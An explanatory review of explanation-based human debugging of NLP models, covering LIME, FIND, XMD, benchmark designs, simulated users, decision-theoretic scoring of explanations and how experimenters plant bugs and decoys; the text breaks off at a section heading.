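# Human debugging of language models from explanations: the problems of benchmarks, simulated users and realistic bugs

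## What is explanation-based human debugging, and what would it take to scale it?

Explanation-based human debugging is a way to repair natural language processing (NLP) models, which are machine learning models that work with text. A person looks at an explanation of how a trained model reaches its outputs and says what is wrong, and the developers, or a program they have written, change the model accordingly. The name comes from *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of the experiments up to that year. The name covers work previously given labels such as "explanatory debugging". The method is meant for cases where the training data misleads the model and someone who knows the subject has to supply what the data lacks.

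*XMD* (2022), which presents an open-source tool for explanation-based debugging, gives the example of a hate speech classifier that associates the word "muslims" with the label "hate". A person can spot this fault from an explanation that marks "muslims" as the main reason for a prediction, and can then tell the system to disregard the word. Test accuracy may not reveal the fault if the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences.

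### Bugs and debugging

In ordinary software, a bug is a mistake in the code. A model can go wrong even when its code is correct, because it has learned something from its data that does not hold elsewhere. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore use a wider definition from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), in which a bug is contamination in the learning or prediction process that makes a model err or "learn error-causing associations". That paper sorts bugs by where the defect lies. The defect may be in the training data, such as wrong labels, or photographs in which every bird has blue sky behind it, from which a classifier can learn that blue sky means bird. It may be in the model, for instance when faulty code has reset some of its weights. Or it may be in the input at test time, which may differ in kind from anything in the training data.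 The blue sky is a shortcut, which many papers call a "spurious correlation". A shortcut is a feature that the model relies on and that goes with a label in the training data without being a reason for it. Most experiments on human debugging deal with shortcuts.

Other researchers use the word "bug" differently. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam and colleagues, 2017) uses it for implementation errors, as in any program. *Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu) calls a single test error a bug if it is particularly damaging or hard to explain, and looks for the smallest set of training labels whose correction would fix it. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) have a language model propose test sentences, let people pick out the valid ones that the target model gets wrong, and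 retrain the target on those failures. People debug the model this way without any explanation of it. The definition affects how many bugs are counted, because several hundred failed tests may all come from one shortcut, which is one bug in the survey's sense.

The meaning of "debugging" varies as well. Some researchers mean only finding the cause of an error, while Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni require that somebody also fix or mitigate it. Software engineers use the term more broadly still. Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, include faults in data processing and in programming frameworks. They compared published techniques with a catalogue of real faults and concluded that research had not addressed 52.6% of the issues reported on GitHub and 70.3% of the problems that practitioners raised in interviews. Many of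 those faults would never show up in an explanation of a model, so the figures do not measure explanation-based debugging, but they do make it reasonable to ask whether researchers are working on the faults that developers have.

### The three steps in one experiment

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni divide explanation-based debugging into three steps: show explanations, collect feedback, and update the model. They illustrate these steps with an experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), in which a classifier had to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older type of model, and it used single words as features, ignoring their order.

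The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out messages from the same collection, but much of that accuracy depended on accidental patterns in the data. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not fix this, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific authors. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested it on web pages, collecting 819 on each of the two subjects. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing. A test on data from a different source than the training data is called an out-of-distribution test.

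For the first step they used LIME, their own method for explaining one prediction at a time. LIME deletes random words from a message, records what the classifier predicts for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to these predictions, with more weight on the versions that stay close to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier, πₓ measures closeness to the message x, L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ω amounts to a cap on the number of words. What the person sees is a short list of words with weights.

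Each participant saw ten messages, with ten words for each. Ribeiro and colleagues compared choosing the messages at random with choosing them by SP-LIME. SP-LIME first gives each word an overall importance based on its weights across all explanations. It then adds messages one at a time, picking the one whose explanation adds the greatest total importance from words not yet covered.

The feedback came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had no training in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed. They marked the words they thought the classifier should not use, and the researchers removed those words and retrained it. In the first round, ten workers produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then inspected each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. A worker needed 3.6 minutes per round on average,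 so the three rounds leading to any one final classifier took a little under 11 minutes of human work.

Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and it rose further with SP-LIME than with random choice. Ribeiro and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no final percentage in the text. A version of the classifier that the researchers had cleaned by hand reached 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test messages, so anyone choosing by ordinary test accuracy would have kept the uncleaned version, which did worse on the web pages.

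This remains a strong demonstration, because the people were real, nobody had planted the bug, and the final test was independent of the data that had caused it. But the conditions made debugging easier. The faulty features were words, which the workers could see and remove directly, and a classifier of this type cannot use a word once it is removed. The workers also needed no expertise to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

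### Kinds of explanation and uses of feedback

LIME gives a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by showing word clouds for the features it has learned. Of the 15 studies in the survey, ten used only local explanations, two used only global ones, and three used both. People have to read local explanations one at a time, and global ones may be too coarse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that their earlier system, FIND, which shows only global explanations, worked better on gender bias in abusive language detection than on the less obvious differences between reviews of different product types.

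LIME's output is also a feature attribution, which scores each word by its contribution to the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several other ways to compute such scores: masking a word and seeing how the output changes, taking gradients with respect to the input, averaging a word's contribution over many combinations of words (Shapley values), or reading off the model's attention weights. Example-based explanations instead identify the training examples that most influenced a prediction, often by estimating how the prediction would change if a given example had been left out of training.

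Which kind of explanation is suitable depends on the bug. In experiments with images, Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions picked out a misleading background. But when they mislabelled training images, the attributions for those images looked much the same as those from a model trained with the right labels. An explanation that traces predictions back to training examples would presumably be better for finding wrong labels.

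People can give explanations too. A rationale is the set of words in an input that a person marks as the reason for the correct label. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives an example from a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The first sentence mentions a blond child, the second says that the child has brown hair, and the annotator marks "blond" and "brown" as the reason for the label "contradiction". The annotator can also write the reason as free text. Current language models produce their own free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning, which are easier to read than a list of scores. Sun warns that such an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the computation that produced the answer. This is a serious problem for debugging,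 because a person who corrects an unfaithful explanation may be correcting something the model never did.

Developers can use the feedback in three ways. The first is to change the model's parameters directly, which requires a model simple enough for a person's judgement to be translated into a number. In two of the surveyed studies, users adjusted the weights of words in a classifier by dragging bars on a chart. In a third, the system raised a word's weight by 20% for the class the user thought it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. This worked, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that nobody knows whether 20% is the best figure.

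Changing the training data is the second option, and it works for any model that one can afford to retrain. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted words; others have corrected labels or added new examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The third option is to change the training process. Hartmann and Sonntag describe the usual technique, which adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

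total loss = classification loss + Σᵢ dist(aᵢ, âᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the score the person's rationale assigns to word i, âᵢ is the score an attribution method extracts from the model, and dist measures the gap between them. The penalty grows as the model relies more on words the person did not mark.

There is little evidence about which option works best for which bug. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that compared update techniques across tasks and models, and a year later Hartmann and Sonntag found almost none.

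### Feedback providers, and the field in 2021

The feedback provider is the person who inspects the explanations and says what should change. Before deployment, this is often the developer. If the model sorts medical records, though, developers rarely know enough medicine and may ask doctors to do it. Crowdworkers can provide feedback when common sense is enough. After deployment, end users can take over. For example, an e-mail program might suggest a folder for a new message, show why, and let the user correct both the suggestion and the reason. A routine would then update the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider developers and experts the safer choice, partly because findings conflict on how giving feedback affects users' trust.

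Evidence on what practitioners want from explanations is mixed. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites research on deployed systems in which mainly engineers and scientists used explanations, and they used them to debug. In interviews with people from industry and academia for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), the most common motive was to justify a model's predictions to clients and users, and improving the model was a further aim. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen the full cycle of explanation, feedback and update widely used outside research.

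The body of research was small. From the 234 papers their search found and the works they started from, they kept 15 studies that used explanations of a language-processing model and human feedback, real or simulated, to repair the model. All 15 used English data. Thirteen included text classification, and only two worked on pretrained language models, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, which are very small by present standards.

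| Who gave the feedback | Studies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants whom the researchers selected | 7 | Naive Bayes (4 studies), BERT or RoBERTa (2), fastText and a visual question-answering model (1) |
| Crowdworkers | 3 | Support vector machine, naive Bayes, convolutional network |
| A simulation | 4 | Logistic regression (all 4) |
| Not reported | 1 | A neural model that answers questions about tables |

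Naive Bayes and logistic regression are simple statistical classifiers with one weight per word and class. No study in the set tested crowdworkers on a pretrained model, and no simulation used a model more complex than logistic regression.

### What "scale" can mean

Scaling the method can mean at least five things, and progress on one may not help with the others.

Scaling can mean using larger models. With LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. Hardware has improved since then, but models have also grown. Retraining is the greater difficulty. Their three rounds of feedback required 310 retrained classifiers for each way of choosing messages, which is easy with a support vector machine but infeasible with a large language model. None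 of the 15 studies measured the total resources needed to explain predictions, give feedback and update the model.

Scaling explanation-based debugging can mean inspecting more data. Each local explanation covers a single input, so what a person finds depends on which inputs she sees. Idahl and colleagues object that evaluations often show participants only inputs that contain the bug, which assumes that someone has already worked out how to choose those inputs.

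This problem is worse for rarer bugs. If a telltale word occurs in 22% of messages, as "Posting" did, a random sample of ten messages will include it about 92% of the time. The chance is about 1% for a word that occurs in one message in a thousand.

When more people debug a model, they disagree about what to change. In the newsgroups experiment, workers using SP-LIME removed about 200 words on average; at least half of the workers chose 174 of these, and all of them chose 68. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't have to settle these differences because they trained a separate classifier from each worker's choices, but a company with one model in service would have to.

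Finally, scaling would mean handling harder tasks. In natural language inference, models make mistakes by relying on grammatical patterns between the two sentences, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni doubt that striking out words will help much. One of the 15 studies asked people for structured statements of their reasoning, including which words should count together and in what order. These statements capture more but take more expertise to write.

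Three obstacles make it hard to tell how far the method has come in any of these respects. First, there is no common benchmark. Most studies compare a model before and after debugging, or compare variants of one system, and each study has its own task, interface and participants. Second, many studies replace the human with a program, called a simulated user, that gives the feedback. This is usually an oracle, which answers from the known correct labels, rationales or list of bugs and so, unlike a person, does not tire or misread an explanation. Third, the bugs may be unrepresentative. Experimenters often use a planted bug, which they put into the model on purpose so that they know the right answer, or a natural bug that is easy to spot. Developers care about the bug distribution, meaning how often each kind of bug occurs in the models that need debugging and how much harm it does. Lertvittayakumjorn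 and Toni report the criticism that many of the bugs in these experiments were obvious artefacts, which a developer could have removed beforehand by deleting punctuation or masking names.

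## What do debugging experiments measure, and why can their results not be compared?

Some studies of debugging with explanations do not produce a repaired model. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl and colleagues sort earlier experiments into four designs that measure quite different things.

### Four test designs

In the "identify and trust" design, participants see the predictions of a model with a known bug, along with explanations. A control group sees only the predictions. The experimenters score how well people identify the wrong reasons behind the predictions and whether they would trust the model in real use. Participants don't have to propose a correction. If every participant gets a faulty model, someone who distrusts all models would get full marks on the trust question. To count false alarms, the experimenters would have to include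 some sound models.

In "model comparison", participants see explanations for two models with similar validation accuracy, only one of which has a bug, and say which they prefer. The score is the share of participants who pick the bug-free model, and guessing gives 50%. A participant can choose correctly with only a vague sense that one model looks odd, and a developer who suspects a bug rarely has a bug-free version of the model for comparison.

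In "identify and improve", participants say what should change, the researchers update the model, and the score is the resulting change in test performance. This design is closest to what a developer wants, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it in their newsgroups experiment. But the score depends on every part of the process, including how the questions are worded and how the researchers retrain the model.

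Experiments on "data contamination" test explanations that point to training examples. The experimenters corrupt part of the training data, for instance by flipping the labels of 10% of the examples, and count how many of the corrupted examples the explanations help to find. They may also measure how much accuracy improves after the labels are corrected. The experimenters know the true labels, so a program can make the corrections. Success in these experiments is weak evidence that the explanations also help to find shortcuts, because a text can have the right label and still contain a misleading word.

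The four scores have no common unit, so one cannot convert a 20-point rise in the share of people who pick the better model into points of accuracy after a repair. Only the improvement design has people complete the whole cycle of explanation, feedback and update, so the rest of the comparison covers only studies that use it.

### FIND: crowdworkers switch off features

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used a convolutional network, a neural classifier that scans text for short phrases, with 30 phrase detectors called features. For each feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activated it most. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said which class each cloud belonged to, or that it could be either. The researchers switched a feature off if the majority did not choose the class that the model used it to support.

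The original network computes its class probabilities as softmax(Wf + b), where f holds the 30 feature values and W and b are the weights and offsets of the output layer. The debugged network computes

softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b),

where Q contains ones except for a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The researchers then retrained W and b on the original training data and left the rest of the network alone. They did this for three networks with different random starting points and averaged the results.

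One test used the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. The workers' answers disabled 14.33 features on average. The test measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight. A class's F1 score combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its members that the model identifies. Macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out newsgroup messages. In the word clouds for atheism, the researchers had noticed many personal names, such as Keith and Gregg, which don't help the model classify the web pages.

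For gender bias, the results went both ways. One classifier had to tell biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, and such classifiers often get female surgeons and male nurses wrong. The researchers measured the bias as

Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|,

where FNR is the rate of false negatives over all texts, FNRₜ is the rate for texts that mention group t, and the sum runs over men and women. This measure fell from 0.338 to 0.149 after the workers' corrections, and the equivalent for false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163.

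The same procedure made the bias worse in a classifier for abusive language, raising the false-positive measure from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers' answers had left these features on. One annotator then switched off every feature with a gendered word, 18 of the 30. This lowered the measure to 0.205 but also lowered macro F1 by 4 points.

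An earlier part of the study comes closer to isolating what people contribute. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, had workers rate the features' word clouds, and split the features by rating into the best, middle and worst ten. They then disabled each group in turn, so the number of disabled features stayed the same and only their rating differed. Macro F1 was 0.732 with all features, 0.676 without the best ten, 0.710 without the middle ten and 0.743 without the worst ten. The order was the same on product reviews, but there even disabling the worst ten lowered the score slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821.

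So the ratings tracked how useful the features were, but the gain on restaurant reviews was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, about 0.04. With a recurrent network, another type of text classifier, however, losing the middle ten features did more harm than losing the best ten. The tests on religion and gender have no such comparison, though it would have been easy to add one by switching off 14 features at random.

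### Yao and colleagues: feedback in the form of rules

By crossing out words or features, people cannot indicate that two words matter only in combination. *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead lets people describe their reasoning in a structured form. In a hate speech example given by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, if "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, the importance scores of both words should increase, along with the score for their interaction.

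People wrote these rules after looking at cases the model got wrong. Yao and colleagues used the rules to assign rough labels to unlabelled texts and to add a term to the training loss that moves the model's attribution scores in the direction the rule specifies. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa and with participants they had selected themselves. On two text classification tasks, they report improved fairness and better performance in the target domain, the kind of text the model will be used on.

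The update in this procedure adds both additional labelled texts and a new loss term, so if the model improves, comparing it before and after the update does not show which of them helped.

### XMD: a repair tool with simulated feedback

In *XMD*, a user clicks on words to raise or lower their importance, either in one training sentence or in every sentence that contains the word. The tool then retrains the model with a penalty of the kind that Hartmann and Sonntag describe:

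L = L_task + L_ER.

L_task is the classification loss. L_ER is the distance between φ(w), the importance score that a gradient-based method gives to word w, and a target t(w), which is 0 if the user removed the word and 1 if the user added it. The tool can measure this distance as mean squared error (MSE) or mean absolute error (MAE).

XMD's interface is designed for people, but a program supplied the feedback in the accuracy experiments. For sentiment analysis, the feedback was rationales that annotators had already marked in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. For hate speech, it was a ready-made list of words for social groups, such as "muslims", which the model was to ignore. The only people who took part in the evaluation were two graduate students in a separate timing test.

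The model was BigBird-Base, a pretrained language model. These are its accuracies on sentiment analysis, in per cent, after training on SST:

| Update | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| MSE | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| MAE | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

Seven of the eight results after the update are better than the baseline. The exception is Amazon with MSE.

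According to the paper's abstract, XMD improves out-of-distribution performance by "up to 18%", but no entry in the 2022 version's tables supports this. The largest gain is on Movies, from 82.0 to 94.5, or 12.5 percentage points (about 15% of the starting value).

The hate speech results are much weaker. The training data was STF, a set of posts from a white supremacist forum, and the other three datasets are out-of-distribution tests. XMD applied the correction to texts the model had classified correctly, to those it had classified incorrectly, or to all of them.

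| Texts used for the update | Loss | STF | HatEval | Gab Hate Corpus | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correctly classified | MSE | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Correctly classified | MAE | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Incorrectly classified | MSE | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Incorrectly classified | MAE | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| All | MSE | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
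| All | MAE | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

Half of the 24 results after an update are below the baseline, and none of the six settings beats it on all four datasets. The largest gain is 3.4 points and the largest loss is 5.2, both on the Gab Hate Corpus. The tables don't show how much results vary between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A developer would also have to choose a setting without seeing the out-of-distribution results. If she chose by accuracy on STF, she would pick the second-to-last setting, which reaches 90.0%. That choice changes accuracy on the other three datasets by +0.2, −0.7 and −0.2 points, so in practice she would gain nothing.

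These tables measure the effect of training with rationales or a word list. The rationales and the list existed before the model did, so the simulated feedback did not depend on the explanations on the screen. The tables therefore do not test whether those explanations help anybody find a bug.

### Why the numbers cannot be put side by side

| | Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | *XMD* |
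|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Occupation, abuse, religion, product and restaurant reviews | Text classification, including hate speech | Sentiment, hate speech |
| Model | Convolutional network | BERT and RoBERTa | BigBird-Base |
| Explanation | Word cloud for each feature | Importance scores for one text | Importance scores, for one text or averaged |
| Feedback | Class that the cloud belongs to | Structured rule | Words to add or remove |
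| Source of feedback | Crowdworkers | Selected participants | Existing annotations and a word list |
| Human effort behind the repair | Ten answers for each of 30 features | Writing rules about errors | None in the accuracy tests |
| Update | Disable features, retrain output layer | Rough labels and a loss term | Loss term |

Any row of this table could account for the difference between XMD's gain of 12.5 points on film reviews and FIND's gain of 6.8 on religious web pages. The starting point matters too, because a model at 82% has more room to improve than one at 93%.

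Two studies' results may not be comparable even when their test data come from the same source. Ribeiro and colleagues and the FIND researchers both trained on the newsgroup messages about religion and tested on web pages that Ribeiro's group had collected. Before any debugging, Ribeiro's classifier had an accuracy of 57.3% on those pages, and FIND's network had a macro F1 of 0.731. These scores don't show that FIND's network needed less debugging, because accuracy and macro F1 are different measures. The test sets also differ in size. Ribeiro's has 1,638 pages, whereas the FIND study lists 1,819.

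The two groups also used different classifiers, and "macro F1" does not always mean the same thing. It is usually the plain average of each class's F1 score. In one of FIND's tests on restaurant reviews, the two classes score 0.681 and 0.334, which average 0.508, but the table gives a macro F1 of 0.599. The researchers presumably used another legitimate formula, which averages precision and recall across the classes first and then calculates F1 from those averages.

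Researchers also disagree about where to look for improvement. *ER-Test* (2022), which examines the kind of training XMD uses, reports that most earlier studies tested such training on data from the same source as the training data. A few looked at unseen datasets, fairness between social groups, or how well the model's explanations match human rationales. The choice can change the conclusion, as in FIND's results on religion, where the same repair counts as a failure on the newsgroup messages and a success on the web pages.

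Experiments with human participants can vary in even more ways. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list the interface, the wording of the questions, the population and the incentives, all of which make user studies hard to replicate.

### The missing controls

Even if every study used the same data, model and metric, a before-and-after score would not measure how much the explanation helped, because other things can cause a gain. Retraining changes a model even without new information. Feedback often contains labels or rationales that would have helped however people arrived at them. Restricting a model to fewer features may make it more robust regardless of which ones are removed. People may also know about the bug already. Many people, if asked which words a hate speech classifier should ignore, would name religious groups without having seen the classifier.

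To test this last possibility, researchers need a control group that answers the same questions and gives the same kind of feedback without seeing an explanation. They then update both groups' models in the same way. A control group that gave no feedback would not be enough, because its knowledge would never reach the model.

A random explanation, which looks like the real one but highlights words by chance, is a stricter control. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people had to recognise deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points over no explanation (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and random highlighting raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random condition, the whole gain would have been attributed to LIME, but its choice of words may account for only about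 3 points. The participants were judging texts, not repairing a model, but the result is still a good reason to include random explanations in debugging experiments, where highlighted words might also make people read more carefully.

Correcting explanations should also be compared with ordinary labelling. If a person spends an hour correcting explanations, the fair comparison is a model trained with the labels she could have produced in that hour. Few studies have made this comparison. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues that compared the two methods for equal time. Yao and colleagues instead measured the time each method needed to produce an equal improvement.

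Finally, automatic methods can reduce reliance on shortcuts without human feedback. Some give more weight to training examples that contradict the shortcut; others generate new examples, such as copies of a text with the genders swapped. *XMD* argues that these methods are limited because they lack information about which biases actually influenced a given model. This is a plausible advantage for explanations, but neither *XMD* nor *FIND* includes an automatic method in its accuracy tables. The comparison matters most for bugs that everyone expects. If the repair is to ignore a standard list of group names, the developer can apply the list without asking anyone to inspect the model.

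### Scoring an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo and colleagues propose a more general way to measure an explanation's value. They assume the person who receives it has a decision to make, and value the explanation by how much it should improve her decision on average. Their method requires a state, which is the fact she does not know, and the probability of each possible state. It also requires a set of actions, a utility that scores each action in each state, and a signal, which is the information she sees before acting.

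For debugging, they suggest treating the correct labels of the test texts as the state, the choice of a debugged model as the action, and that model's test accuracy as the utility. The signal consists of the test texts, the old model's predictions and the explanations.

Someone with no signal can do no better than pick the action that is best on average:

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)],

where u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s. With a signal v, she can pick the best action for each value of the signal:

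R_V = E_v[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]].

The value of the signal is R_V − R₀, the most that anyone could gain from it. People who misread the signal will gain less.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A developer has a hate speech classifier that may or may not rely on the word "muslims". From experience, she thinks that one such classifier in five does. She can leave the model as it is, or hide the word and retrain. Hiding the word costs some accuracy if the model was sound. The accuracy in use would be:

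| | Sound model (80%) | Model with the shortcut (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 90% | 70% |
| Hide the word and retrain | 86% | 84% |

Without further information, leaving the model alone gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86.0% on average and hiding the word gives 85.6%, so she should leave it alone. If she knew which kind of model she had, she could choose the better action each time and average 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 84 = 88.8%. An explanation can therefore raise her average by at most 2.8 points.

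Now suppose that an attribution method highlights the word in 90% of the models with the shortcut and in 10% of the sound ones. Her best policy is to hide the word whenever it is highlighted. Models with the shortcut then average 82.6% and sound models 89.6%, which gives 88.2% overall. The explanation gains her 2.2 of the possible 2.8 points.

If an experimenter plants this shortcut, hiding the word raises accuracy by 14 points, from 70% to 84%. But if the shortcut is certain to be there, hiding the word is the right choice with or without an explanation, so the explanation has no value. It has some value if the experimenter plants one of several possible bugs and the developer has to find out which.

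Guo and colleagues call what people actually gain from an explanation its behavioural value, defined as their average performance with the explanation minus their performance without it. Comparing this value with the theoretical limit helps to show whether an explanation failed because there was little to gain or because people did not use what was available.

In two sentiment tasks that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, four kinds of explanation had effects of between −2 and +1 points. The explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, and Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the explanations' failure before the study began.

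They also tried the method on a task closer to debugging. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, and the task was to identify which kind of model was shown. The explanations were sparse autoencoder latents, which are directions extracted from a model's internal activity and often readable as concepts. Seeing only the most important latent did not improve accuracy, while seeing five improved it by 4 points. The theoretical value stopped rising at three latents, and even with five there was still much room for improvement. However, the test used the language model Qwen3-14B in place of people, and the task did not include repairing a model. The method has not yet been shown to help in a full cycle of debugging with human feedback.

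Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is a function of the two. On this view, explanations help only because people fail to use all the information they have. This result fits a doctor who works with one fixed model, but not every debugging task. If the unknown is a fact about the model, as in the developer's case above, even a perfect reasoner can learn something new from an explanation. For example, two classifiers may both label a sentence as hateful, one because of an insult and the other because of the word "muslims". The input and the prediction are identical, and only the attributions differ.

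The proof does apply when the state is the set of correct test labels, as in the paper's debugging example. But the perfect reasoner then already knows how texts and labels are related, so she could write down the best possible classifier instead of debugging the old one. The theoretical limit may therefore be far above what any repair could reach.

The method also needs numbers that are hard to get. Texts vary so much that each may occur only once in the data, which would make a perfect reasoner look infallible. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts, but the limit is then strictly valid only if the people in the study also see the grouped versions. The utility has to reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If this is uncertain, they suggest calculating the value under many utilities and reporting the lowest. The time people spend does not count unless someone subtracts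 it.

The probabilities of the states are even harder to determine. The developer in the example knew that one in five classifiers had the shortcut, but real developers seldom have such a figure. In an experiment with planted bugs, the experimenters choose it.

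## How are bugs planted in a model, and how is it checked that the model learned them?

Experimenters plant a bug so that they have a known fault to check participants' answers against. In a model with only natural bugs, nobody has a full list of the faults, so when a participant objects to a word, the experimenters cannot be sure whether the model relied on it. Attribution methods cannot settle the question, because they give conflicting results. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four of them on the same film review and the same BERT model. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in between, so a developer could not use the scores to tell whether the model was judging films by the famous names in them.

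Bastings and colleagues planted their own shortcuts, so they could tell which methods were right. On BERT, a simple method that ranks words by the size of their gradients put 87% to 100% of the planted words at the top, depending on the dataset. A common variant, which multiplies the gradient by the input, put only 29% to 59% there. On an older recurrent network, the order of the methods was mostly reversed.

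### Faults that show in the predictions

The simplest way to plant a bug is to flip labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images for a network that classified birds and dogs. Its test accuracy was 88%, compared with 94% for the network trained on correct labels. Three of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey planted wrong labels, and all three used simulated feedback.

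Four of the 15 studies trained a model on a small subset of the data, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did with 500 restaurant reviews. With so few examples, accidental patterns look reliable, and the model learns some of them. But the experimenters do not choose which ones, so they get a poor model without knowing which bugs it has.

Experimenters can also alter the weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of an image network with random ones, starting at the last layer and working backwards.

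All these faults make predictions wrong, so a developer can often catch them by monitoring accuracy. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw a model's predictions and attributions and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model with flipped labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, and participants overwhelmingly based their decision on its predictions. They rejected the model with a reset last layer for the same reason. They were less sure about a model that relied on the background of the picture. Its median ratings were 2 or 3, and some participants recommended it.

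Flipped labels are not always obvious. An accuracy of 88% may look respectable to someone without a clean model to compare it with.

### Decoys

A decoy is a shortcut that experimenters plant by altering or filtering the training data. If the test data contains the same decoy, test accuracy won't reveal that the model relies on it, but an explanation might.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used a recurrent network and planted three decoys in the film-review sentences of SST. They first inserted "text" at a random place in every positive sentence and "video" in every negative one. Accuracy on unaltered test sentences was then 56.6%, close to guessing. When they marked the two classes with "the" and "a" instead, accuracy was 57.8%. The third decoy used "she" and "he". Only about 2% of the training sentences contained these pronouns, so they tested this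 decoy only on sentences containing them, and accuracy was 64.2%.

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl and colleagues made a decoy by deleting every negative sentence containing "movie" from SST, so that the word occurred only in positive sentences.

They describe a decoy d by three quantities, adapted from an analysis of accidental cues by Niven and Kao. Let X be the dataset, X_d the examples that contain the decoy, and nₖ the number of examples in X_d with label k. Then

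applicability: a = |X_d|

productivity: p = maxₖ nₖ / a

coverage: c = a / |X|.

Applicability is the number of examples the decoy affects, and coverage is that number as a share of the dataset. Productivity is the accuracy, on the affected examples, of always predicting the label that goes with the decoy.

In an invented dataset of 20 reviews, ten positive and ten negative, the word "movie" occurs in three of each. One experimenter deletes the three negative reviews that contain "movie". Another starts from the original 20 and inserts the word "text" in every positive review.

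| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie", original data | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| "movie", after deletion | 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/17 ≈ 0.18 |
| "text", after insertion | 10 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

Deletion doubles the productivity of "movie" but halves its applicability. It also leaves ten positive reviews against seven negative ones.

A word's productivity has to be compared with a baseline, which depends on how common each class is. With two equally common classes, a word that carries no information about the class has a productivity of about 0.5. But Bastings and colleagues also used a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic, and there such a word would have a productivity of about 0.91, because most comments are harmless.

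### Adoptable and natural

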